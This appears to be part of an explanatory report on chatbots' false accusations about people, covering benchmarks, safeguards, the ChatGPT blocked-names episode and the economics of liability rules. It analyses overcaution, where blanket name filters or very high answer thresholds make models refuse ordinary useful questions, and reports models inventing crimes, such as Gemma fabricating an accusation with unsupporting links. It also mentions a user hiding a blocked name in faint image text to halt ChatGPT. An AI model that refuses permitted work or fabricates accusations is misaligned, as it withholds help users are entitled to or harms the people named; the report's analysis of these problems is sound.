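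The benchmark defines "hallucination rate" more narrowly, as the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model didn't get right. For Fable 5.2, that is about 12 out of 21, or a little under 60%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, 4%, so it gave wrong answers to no more than about 4% of all the questions. But its main score was at most 64, so it got no more than about 65% right. Gemini 4 Carbon therefore looks safer for people whom a chatbot might falsely accuse, while Fable 5.2 gives users more correct information.

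| Model and test | Right | Wrong | Declined or incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 79% | about 12% | about 9% |
| Apertus 1.5 (70 billion parameters), short factual questions | 23.3% | 59.6% | 17.1% |
| Apertus 1.5 (8 billion parameters), short factual questions | 15.2% | 71.5% | 13.3% |

The two tests use different questions, so the table doesn't measure exactly how far apart the models are. The top models have improved quickly, however. In November 2025, according to Artificial Analysis (2025), the best models scored only slightly above zero on the original benchmark, and the new version is harder for most models because it drops questions that had become too easy.

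Neither test focuses on people. OpenAI used to report results on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. In April 2025, the hallucination rate was 16% for its o1 model and 48% for the newer and smaller o4-mini, according to Blockchain News' *personqa benchmark reveals increasing hallucination rates in openai models*. Those models are long out of date, but the results show that a newer model can hallucinate more often about people.

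OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, when OpenAI reran conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. The card's hallucination section does not separately test statements about people. Because OpenAI chose only conversations with flagged errors, the results don't show how often Astra makes errors in ordinary use, let alone how often it makes false accusations.

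### Checking answers against sources

A developer can have the software search for sources, split the model's draft answer into separate claims, and use a second model to compare each claim with the page it cites. The software then removes any claim the page doesn't support. Such a check could have helped Wolf River Electric and James Keene.

Checking a claim against its source can't catch an accusation that is false in the source. It can also miss misleading omissions, or cases where the page supports the claim but is about someone else.

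Search is least useful for people who have little public information about them. Kalai and his co-authors note that ordinary scoring still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing. Developers therefore need a rule for empty results, such as requiring the model to report that it found no reliable information about the person.

A check that removes unsupported claims about people will also remove many true claims if unsupported ones are rare. Suppose 300 of 10,000 claims have no support. A check that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 3% of the others removes 270 unsupported claims and 291 supported ones. The check may also remove a true claim because its support is spread over several pages.

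### Separating people with the same name

To avoid confusing people who share a name, developers can make the software check for a second matching detail, such as a date of birth, hometown or employer, before it combines facts from different pages. If 100 people share a name, one of them has a criminal conviction, and a user is equally likely to mean any of them, the name alone gives only a 1% chance that the user means the person with the conviction.

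This safeguard could have prevented the mix-up between Jeffery Battle and Jeffrey Leon Battle, who had completely different backgrounds. It is less reliable for distinguishing a father and son who share a name and address, and it does not prevent the model from inventing an accusation from scratch.

Requiring a match on more than a name also suppresses true information from pages that give only a name, as many local news reports do. Asking the user for more details can recover some of this information, but a user checking a contractor may not know the contractor's date of birth. The software could make more matches if the developer collected more personal details, but that would reduce the privacy of the people the requirement is supposed to protect.

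### Stricter checks for accusations

A wrong date of birth usually does much less damage than a false accusation of fraud, so it makes sense to require more confidence for the accusation. Developers can use the scoring rule to choose the level. If a false accusation does $200 of harm on average and a true one is worth $50 to users, the penalty should be 4 times the reward. Setting t/(1−t) equal to 4 gives a threshold of 80%. If the average harm were $5,000, the threshold would be about 99%. AA-Omniscience subtracts only one point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%, so a model tuned to that score would make accusations with far too little confidence.

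A developer could use a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to find sentences that accuse a named person of a crime or other serious misconduct. The software would then require a court record or two independent reports, along with a detail besides the name that identifies the person. It would also check that the answer matches the stage of the case, to catch answers that report a charge as a conviction.

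The classifier could miss an accusation that readers have to infer, such as a claim that a business keeps changing its name to avoid its customers. The stricter rules would also hide true accusations that haven't reached a court, including those from a newspaper's well-documented investigation that no other outlet has confirmed. A developer could let the newspaper's report through if the answer names the newspaper and makes clear that the accusation is unproven.

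The Apertus report contains one of the few published tests for false statements about people. Before the October 2026 release, Xu and colleagues questioned the models in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian about private people. In one test, they tried to get a model to confirm a lawsuit that didn't exist. In another, they looked for biographies that had enough correct details to identify a real person but were otherwise wrong.

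In most cases, the models declined to write the biography. When they did write one, they added a disclaimer or left out the details that would have tied it to a real person. They almost always refused to accept the nonexistent lawsuit as real, except in Serbian, which the researchers had chosen as a language with relatively little training text. The researchers didn't consider the Serbian results serious enough to block the release, because Apertus 1.5 still did better than other commonly used open models.

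The report gives no counts for these tests, so the size of the failure in Serbian is unknown. But in Serbian the models were also worse at warning users about harmful health advice and refused fewer requests about weapons. The safeguards seem to have worked less well in Serbian in general, and a developer that tested only in English would have missed the problem.

### The names that ChatGPT wouldn't print

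In late November 2024, ChatGPT users noticed that the name "David Mayer" made the chatbot stop with an error message. They soon found other names that did the same, including Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, the television anchor David Faber, and Guido Scorza, a member of Italy's data-protection authority. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributed the errors to a fixed filter on the chatbot's output. It suggested that OpenAI had first used the filter in 2023, after Hood complained that ChatGPT had described him as a convicted criminal.

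Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* dismissed this explanation as speculation. OpenAI called the block on David Mayer a mistake by one of its tools and removed it, but wouldn't discuss the other names. The explanation is plausible for Hood and Turley, who had publicly complained about false accusations. It is weaker for Zittrain, who said he hadn't asked OpenAI to exclude him.

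A name filter catches every false statement that uses the name, including rewordings that a filter for particular accusations could miss. But it doesn't catch a misspelled name or a description such as "the mayor who went to prison for bribery." The ChatGPT filter also didn't apply to the service through which other businesses use OpenAI's models, so another company's chatbot could still have displayed a false accusation against Hood. The filter protected only people on its list, and Ars Technica found that Mark Walters, who was suing OpenAI at the time, wasn't on it.

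The filter also blocked every true statement about the people on the list. Turley told The New York Times that it was chilling for academics to be falsely accused and then "effectively erased" (*Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's Name?*, 2024).

People who shared a listed name had the same problem without any benefit. Ars Technica estimated that hundreds or thousands of people are named David Mayer. A teacher with a student of that name couldn't have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. Someone could also have put a listed name on a web page to stop ChatGPT from processing the page, and one engineer interrupted a conversation by hiding "David Mayer" in faint text inside an image.

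A Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list once used "David Mayer" as an alias. The family of David Mayer, a theater professor in Manchester, England, told The New York Times that this had disrupted his travel, payments and academic mail for years, until he died in 2023, aged 94. OpenAI wouldn't say whether its filter was connected to his case, but the filter and the watch list had the same flaw, because a name alone doesn't identify a person.

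After OpenAI removed its block on the name "David Mayer", ChatGPT responded to questions about him by explaining that several people had that name and asking for more context, according to Entrepreneur. That response avoids mixing up facts about different people and still lets the user find the right one.

### Correcting answers after a complaint

A developer that receives a complaint about a false statement can store a verified correction and add it to the model's prompt whenever a question seems to be about the person concerned. For Hood, the correction might be that he reported the bribery and was never charged. Unlike blocking his name, this would still let the model answer other questions about him.

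This catches the false claim in the complaint and probably close variations of it. A false claim that nobody has complained about could still get through. The software also has to identify the right person, or it might attach Hood's correction to another Brian Hood.

Developers can test whether corrections work by asking the original question, and similar ones, many times. OpenAI ran a related test on GPT-6 Astra, measuring how often it repeated errors that users had flagged, and found it significantly less likely to do so than its predecessor. A test for complaints about people would also need to include different wordings and languages.

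Developers can sometimes reduce false statements by changing the whole product rather than correcting what it says about one person. Popchanovska and colleagues found no report of a restriction specific to Holmen after ChatGPT's false murder story about him, only of the general change that let ChatGPT search the web. That change can help people who never complained, but the story could still return when ChatGPT answers without searching.

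Corrections can suppress true information if the developer accepts complaints without checking them. Someone with a real fraud conviction, for example, has a reason to call it a fabrication. But people often can't prove that something never happened, so hiding the accusation unless the developer can find a reliable source for it would be fairer than asking them for evidence. The developer also has to review corrections from time to time, because a statement that someone has never faced charges may stop being true.

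Developers of open models can't correct copies that other people already run, but they can make updates easier to distribute. The Apertus team requires people to register before downloading its models, partly so it can send them updates.

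## How liability rules change the incentive to prevent false statements

A developer pays for every safeguard against false accusations, but most of the benefit goes to people who never bought its product. How much it spends on safeguards therefore depends partly on how much it expects to lose without them. Economists first developed the theory of these incentives for accidents such as car crashes. Applied to fabrications, the theory predicts that developers with too little liability will let their models output guesses about people, and that those with too much will make their models refuse to answer useful questions.

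### Care, activity and the cheapest precaution

Before the 1960s, economists who thought about accidents mainly asked how best to compensate the victims, according to a later reassessment of *The Costs of Accidents*, a 1970 book by the law professor Guido Calabresi. Calabresi asked who could prevent the harm, and argued that in some situations the party able to do so most cheaply should pay. The Federalist Society's *Best Cost Avoider* gives the example of a factory whose pollution bothers a household. If installing a filter costs less than moving the household, the factory should pay.

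Most false accusations are probably easiest for the developer to prevent. It can build one automated check that covers every user, whereas Frederick Riehl needed an hour and a half to establish that one answer about Mark Walters was false. The person accused usually can't prevent anything, because nobody tells them about the conversation. Invented citations are different, since a lawyer has to read the cases in a brief anyway.

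*Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) sets out the standard model, in which the goal is to minimize the cost of precautions plus the expected harm. In its example, an accident causes a loss of 100 and has a 15% chance of happening if the injurer does nothing, so the expected loss is 15. Moderate care costs 3 and cuts the chance to 10%, for a total of 13. High care costs 6 and cuts the chance to 8%, for a total of 14. Moderate care is therefore best, even though high care would prevent more accidents.

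An injurer that faces no liability takes no care, because it would pay for precautions that benefit someone else. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for all the harm it causes, so it chooses moderate care. Negligence leads to the same choice if courts require moderate care. For example, an injurer would rather spend 3 on that care than face an expected liability of 15.

Strict liability and negligence differ in how they affect the amount of an activity people do. Shavell gives the example of walking a dangerous dog. Under negligence, an owner who uses a leash doesn't pay for bites that still happen, and so has no reason to walk the dog less often. For a chatbot, the activity is answering questions about people. Under negligence, a developer that takes reasonable care has little reason to hold back answers about the criminal records of obscure people, even if some of those answers do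 more harm than good.

Shavell also distinguishes harm to customers from harm to strangers. Customers who know that a product is dangerous will pay less for it, so the manufacturer has a reason to make it safer even without liability. But the price doesn't reflect harm to strangers, and most people a language model describes are not its customers. Users want accuracy too, since a homeowner who rejects a good roofer because of a fabrication loses something, but the roofer usually loses more.

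### A $2 million safeguard

Suppose a chatbot makes 1,000 false accusations a year, each causing $10,000 of harm. A safeguard costing $2 million a year would reduce them to 200. It would prevent 800 accusations and $8 million of harm, so the developer should adopt it. (All these figures are invented.)

If only 5% of subjects recover their losses, the developer pays 50 people a total of $500,000 a year. With the safeguard, it would pay 10 people a total of $100,000. The safeguard costs $2 million and would save only $400,000, so the developer declines to adopt it. The developer would break even only if 25% of subjects recovered their losses.

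A recovery rate as low as 5% is plausible because many subjects never learn of the accusation, can't show who read it or can't afford to sue. The developer's other costs strengthen its incentive, though. If each of the 50 suits cost $40,000 to defend, preventing 40 of them would save another $1.6 million, just enough for the safeguard to break even. The risk of losing customers over bad publicity could then make it worthwhile.

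In theory, courts could also make up for the victims who don't sue by awarding the few who do 20 times their losses, or $200,000 each. American courts have limited room to do this because *Gertz* restricts punitive damages.

### When a model should answer

Liability also affects how confident a model has to be before it answers. Suppose a right answer earns the developer v, a false one costs it L, and an answer has probability p of being right. Declining earns nothing. Answering earns, on average:

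pv − (1 − p)L

This is positive when p is greater than L/(v + L), so answering is worthwhile only above that threshold. The formula matches the benchmark scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed, with legal and commercial losses in place of lost points.

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 unit and a false one causes 9 units of harm. If the developer bears all the harm, its threshold is 0.9, which is also the best threshold for everyone affected. The table applies several values of L to the previous section's 1,000 hypothetical questions, which a calibrated model can answer with 30% to 95% confidence.

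| Cost of a false answer to the developer (L) | Threshold | True answers | False answers | Total benefit minus total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 820 | 180 | −800 |
| 0.45 (5% of the harm) | 0.31 | 790 | 110 | −200 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 790 | 110 | −200 |
| 9 (all of the harm) | 0.9 | 570 | 30 | 300 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With L at 1, the model gives doubtful answers that do more harm than good. With L at 99, it refuses all 1,000 questions, which prevents every false accusation but withholds 570 true answers that were worth the risk.

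A developer can become too cautious even if courts set damages correctly, because it doesn't collect the full value of a true answer. A homeowner who uses one to avoid a dishonest contractor may save thousands of dollars but pay the developer only a few cents. If the developer collects a tenth of the value, v is 0.1, and full liability raises the confidence it needs before answering to 9/9.1, or about 0.99.

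If the developer bore only a tenth of the harm, the threshold would return to 0.9. But the developer would then decline the $2 million safeguard, because it would save only $800,000 in damages. The share of the harm that produces a sensible threshold is therefore too small to give the developer a reason to buy the safeguard. A negligence rule could in principle produce both a sensible threshold and sensible investment, because a court can weigh the harm against the answer's value to users instead of the developer's revenue. To do so, the court would need good information about both the harm and that value.

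*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) warns that, instead of making its model refuse to answer, a company could avoid liability by tuning it to produce only positive statements, which is easier than making it accurate. Such a model would defame almost nobody, but it would recommend dishonest contractors as readily as honest ones.

### How each rule would change behavior

The table shows what each rule would encourage if everyone acted in their own financial interest. Immunity, as used here, protects developers and deployers but not users who repeat an accusation offline.

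| Rule | Developer | Deployer | User | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity | Fixes the errors that customers notice | Chooses a model on price and popularity | Checks before repeating an accusation | Complains publicly, since suing is pointless |
| Negligence | Adopts and documents the precautions a court would expect | Blocks topics its product doesn't need | Checks serious accusations before repeating them | Looks for evidence of a safer design |
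| Actual malice | Avoids learning about particular errors | Leaves testing to the developer | Repeats accusations without looking into them | Sends detailed complaints to prove knowledge |
| Liability after notice | Waits for complaints, then removes the disputed statement | Removes it too, without investigating | Loses some true information | Keeps checking what chatbots produce about them |
| Strict liability | Takes every precaution that saves more than it costs, and refuses many questions | Raises prices or drops the feature | Pays more and gets fewer answers | Needs proof of falsity, publication and harm, but not of fault |
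| User-only responsibility | Relies on warnings, unless users will pay for accuracy | Adds its own warning | Checks, or keeps the accusation private | Has to find the person who repeated it |

The actual malice standard has the most perverse effect, because it can penalize a company for checking its model for errors. Suppose a developer tests its model on 10,000 questions about private people and finds 400 false accusations. The test report could become a plaintiff's best evidence, whereas a rival that never ran the test would have no report to disclose. Shavell noticed a similar problem in product research, where starting an investigation can create evidence that the company should have done more.

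*Operational Agency* (2026) proposes treating developers as knowing about any risk identified in their own logs or internal assessments. That would help plaintiffs, but it would make testing even less attractive unless the law also penalized companies that didn't test. Negligence law can do this by treating reasonable testing as part of due care.

Another approach is to hold developers liable based on their general knowledge that models make things up. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024) considers a defense for people who had no reason to suspect that they were contributing to a libel, and concludes that it is very hard to describe developers as unaware of hallucinations. If a court accepted this reasoning, developers would no longer gain a legal advantage by not testing their models. But because every developer knows that models hallucinate, the rule would come close to strict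 liability.

Disclaimers are popular because they cost almost nothing. If a liability rule gives them much weight, a developer will add one before paying for a source check. In Shavell's model, both sides should take precautions when each can reduce the risk cheaply, and a warning helps if the user can easily check the answer. But if courts gave credit only for specific warnings, such as a note that the software found no source for an accusation, developers would have a reason to build systems that generate them.

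Liability after notice leads companies to remove true statements. Suppose a developer receives 1,000 complaints a month, 700 of them justified, and a proper investigation costs $100 per complaint, or $100,000 in total. Removing all 1,000 statements costs the developer almost nothing, since it earns very little from any one fact about a person, but users lose 300 true statements. The rule also gives the developer no reason to prevent the first false accusation, and some reason to make its complaint form hard to find. Requiring complainants to identify the exact statement, and letting companies keep anything that matches a court record, would reduce wrongful removals.

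An advantage of strict liability is that courts don't need to know which precautions were available. The developer has a reason to take every worthwhile precaution, including those an outsider would never discover. American courts normally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, which would rule out chatbots, since nearly half of US adults had used them by June 2026. Shavell (2018) argues against requiring that the activity be uncommon in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*. For false accusations, though, the harder obstacles to strict liability are *Gertz* and the loss of useful answers.

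### Whether it matters which company pays

Economists often argue that when two companies have a contract, it makes little difference which one the law holds liable, because they can adjust the price. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) tests this idea in a mathematical model of one developer and several competing deployers. The developer first chooses how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each deployer over the fee. The deployers then add safety training of their own and compete for customers.

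In the basic version, only deployers pay for accidents. The developer still has some reason to make its model safer, because deployers will pay more for a safer model. But it may invest less in safety than would maximize the industry's profits, since bargaining gives it only part of what the deployers gain. Competition generally pushes the deployers to spend more on safety than would maximize those profits.

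If lawmakers move some of the deployers' existing liability to the developer, nothing changes in Tsoy's model except the fee, which rises to cover the developer's new costs. Additional liability has two opposite effects. It gives companies more to gain from preventing errors, but it also makes the business less profitable and therefore smaller. Safety investment rises or falls with the product:

(1 − a − w) × b

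Here b is the cost of errors that more training could prevent, a covers production costs and the errors that no amount of training would prevent, and w is the cost of running the model. Suppose 1 − a − w is 0.5 and b is 0.02, which gives 0.010. New liability that adds 0.05 to a and 0.01 to b raises the product to 0.45 × 0.03, or 0.0135, so companies invest more. If it adds 0.2 to a and only 0.005 to b, the product falls to 0.3 × 0.025, or 0.0075, and they invest less. (The numbers are invented to illustrate the formula.)

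Liability is likely to work best for errors that developers know how to prevent, such as citing articles that don't exist. The theoretical model assumes that safety training never makes the product less useful, but safeguards that hide true accusations do.

Tsoy's result about moving liability depends on the companies paying what they owe. If a marketplace goes bankrupt after its chatbot defames a roofer, letting him sue the developer increases the total that the companies pay. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that contracts allocate losses between the developer and the deployer but not to the person harmed, and argues that when several parties could each reduce the harm, any party not exposed to losses will invest too little in prevention.

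### What companies have done after complaints

Google's Gemma models are the clearest recent example of a company changing a product after the product generated false accusations. Robby Starbuck sued Google on October 22, 2025 over false statements by its AI, including Gemma. At a later hearing, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, questioned a Google representative about fake news articles in which Gemma linked her and Starbuck to child abuse.

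Blackburn later found that, when asked "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?", Gemma invented an accusation by a state trooper during a 1998 campaign and gave links that didn't support it, according to Outlook Business' *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio*. She wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and called the answer defamation.

On October 31, Google announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, "to prevent confusion." According to VentureBeat, Google said that people who weren't developers had been asking Gemma factual questions, a use it had never intended. Developers could still connect their own software to the model. The Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *ICYMI in TechCrunch* (2025) linked the removal to her letter.

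In Shavell's terms, Google reduced the activity rather than taking more care. Fewer people could put questions to Gemma, but nothing in the announcement suggested that its answers had become more accurate. Blackburn objected in a second letter, published in *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025). By her account, Google had replied that hallucinations were unavoidable and that the removal was a sufficient response. She answered that Google's flagship model, Gemini, didn't invent any crimes when asked the same question, and that Google therefore knew how to prevent the harm.

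The comparison suggests that a safer design existed, but it is based on one question. Google also runs Gemini on its own computers, where it can add filters and search tools, so the comparison doesn't show that Google could have built the same protection into a model that people run on a laptop.

The withdrawal is weak evidence about the effect of liability, because Google faced a lawsuit, a Senate hearing and bad publicity within a few days. Political pressure probably mattered a good deal. A senator can call a company's executives to a hearing without proving publication, fault or damages. James Keene had no such power when Google apologized to him and then allegedly repeated the accusation.

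Legal pressure is easier to identify in Italy, where OpenAI introduced a way to request erasure after the data-protection regulator blocked ChatGPT in 2023. Google's summary about the Munich publishers also changed after their lawyers complained, months before the court's order. By contrast, OpenAI probably connected ChatGPT to the web for commercial reasons, and the change happened to stop the false story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen.

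Market pressure alone can improve accuracy. The best scores on Artificial Analysis's knowledge benchmark rose sharply between November 2025 and October 2026, though no American court appears to have ordered a developer to pay damages for a fabrication during that time. But the benchmark covers subjects such as law and health, where paying customers notice mistakes. They are much less likely to notice a false statement about a stranger, so developers may be slower to reduce those errors.

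Shavell described research on how liability affects accident rates as somewhat limited, and much of what he cited was about cars. Researchers could study chatbots by asking them the same questions about private people in countries with different laws, before and after an important ruling. They might find little difference between countries even if liability reduced false statements, because a developer that sells one model worldwide may adapt it to the strictest country's law.

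### Arguments over who should pay

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) proposes asking who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. The answer to both is usually the developer or a large deployer. The paper also warns against treating an AI system as an independent agent, because companies could then avoid liability by failing to control it.

Some scholars would go further and hold developers strictly liable. According to *Acting with AI* (2026), David Vladeck argued in 2014 that strict liability may be the only stable way to allocate the harm from advanced AI, and Morgan developed the idea in 2023, focusing on system defects. In *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* (2026), Bhardwaj wants American courts to hold the companies accountable.

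One reply is that product liability may not be worth its cost. Shavell himself reached that conclusion for a wide range of products in a 2010 article with Mitchell Polinsky, as Hylton (2013) notes. John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky published a rebuttal the same year. The case against product liability is strongest where buyers know about the danger and can choose another product, so it is weaker when the injured person is the subject of a chatbot's false statement and never chose the chatbot. Dickinson instead objects to new AI statutes, arguing that legislators can't gather enough information to write detailed rules for such a fast-changing technology. That supports letting courts apply negligence, which would still make some developers pay.

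OpenAI argued for user responsibility in the Nippon Life suit. A user often knows things the developer doesn't, such as which of two people with the same name they meant, and decides whether to repeat the answer. *Operational Agency* accepts that a developer may not be liable when a user deliberately gets around strong safeguards, though a manufacturer must still design against reasonably foreseeable misuse.

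Holding users responsible works well for invented court citations. It works badly when an employer rejects an applicant because of a model's false accusation, since the applicant doesn't know what happened and the developer has no reason to improve the model.

Shared liability would give each party a reason to help prevent false statements. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* favors this approach wherever several parties can reduce the harm. Colorado adopted a version of it in 2026 for discrimination claims over certain automated decisions, dividing fault between developers and deployers according to how much each contributed. *Acting with AI* would divide responsibility according to how the person and the AI system worked together, but this requires records of the interaction, which the subject of a false statement seldom has.

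Juries may also divide fault in unexpected ways. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases about AI accidents, including a voice-cloning scam and a deletion of business data. About 36% put some of the blame on the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that the system couldn't legally be at fault and had them divide the blame again among the victim, the deployer and the user.

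One participant first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The second time, the participant assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the deployer, 45% to the user and none to the AI. If the loss were $100,000 and the law reduced the victim's compensation by their share of the fault, the victim would receive $15,000 less under the second allocation.

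When the AI was no longer among the parties to blame, some of its share went to the victim or the user, not just the deployer, in 73% of the responses that had blamed it. Part of this is arithmetic, since everyone else's percentage rises when one party drops out. After allowing for that, Nguyen and colleagues still found a shift toward the victim or the user in 27% of responses. None of the scenarios involved defamation, and jurors might put less blame on a victim who did nothing to cause the false statement. But they could still move blame from the company to the user, who may have no money to pay damages.

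Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI. Under that rule, the victim can collect the full award from any defendant who shares the fault, and the defendants then divide the cost among themselves. This would protect victims when the user is bankrupt. But it could also leave a company that was 5% at fault paying nearly the whole award, which would give it another reason to refuse questions about people.

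For invented accusations, the best combination seems to be negligence liability for developers and deployers, with a duty to test, plus liability for users who carelessly repeat what they read. This wouldn't compensate everyone, because even with the $2 million safeguard in place, the people named in the remaining 200 accusations would bear $2 million of harm.

### Small developers and open-weight models

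The same safeguard may be worthwhile for a large developer but not for a small one. Suppose a small company's chatbot makes 100 false accusations a year, and the safeguard still costs $2 million. It would prevent 80 accusations and $800,000 of harm, so a court applying negligence shouldn't require it. If ten such companies shared it for $200,000 each, all of them should use it.

Liability might still not persuade a company to adopt a safeguard against false statements if the company can't pay for the harm they cause. Without the safeguard, a company with $300,000 in assets would face $1 million in claims. The safeguard costs $200,000 and reduces the claims to $200,000, but the company would have only $100,000 left to pay them. It would go bankrupt either way, so it gains nothing by adopting the safeguard.

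Compulsory insurance could help prevent false statements, because insurers would pay the claims and could demand testing before selling a policy. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that insurers have a reason to reduce only the harm for which their policyholders could be liable. Insurers can also exclude AI from a policy, which removes even that reason. Small developers would find compulsory cover harder to afford, which would favor the largest companies.

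The original developer of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, can't correct copies that other people run. Blackburn wrote that developers had already put Gemma, one such model, into hundreds of applications.

Liability after notice fits the original developer poorly because its best chance to prevent harm comes before release, when it can test the model on questions about private people and publish the results. A negligence rule could focus on what the developer did at that stage. The business running a copy of the model can act after a complaint, for example by adding a filter or moving to a newer version, so it makes sense to hold that business responsible then.

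Strict liability for every copy would probably end many open releases. If a developer earns v from each right answer and pays L for each false one, it breaks even only when its model's accuracy reaches L/(v + L). A developer that gives its model away earns almost nothing from a right answer, and as v approaches zero, that threshold approaches 1, so almost no level of accuracy would justify the release. Google has more to gain than a university because Gemma can attract customers to its paid services, but neither collects much of the value that other people get from a free model.

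Leaving open-weight developers with no liability also has drawbacks. Tsoy finds that deployers using an open-weight model generally end up with less total safety investment than those buying from a developer, because each has to do the safety work alone. Some people who run these models also have no money or can't be traced. In those cases, if the original developer took reasonable care before release, the subject of a false statement will usually have nobody to recover damages from.
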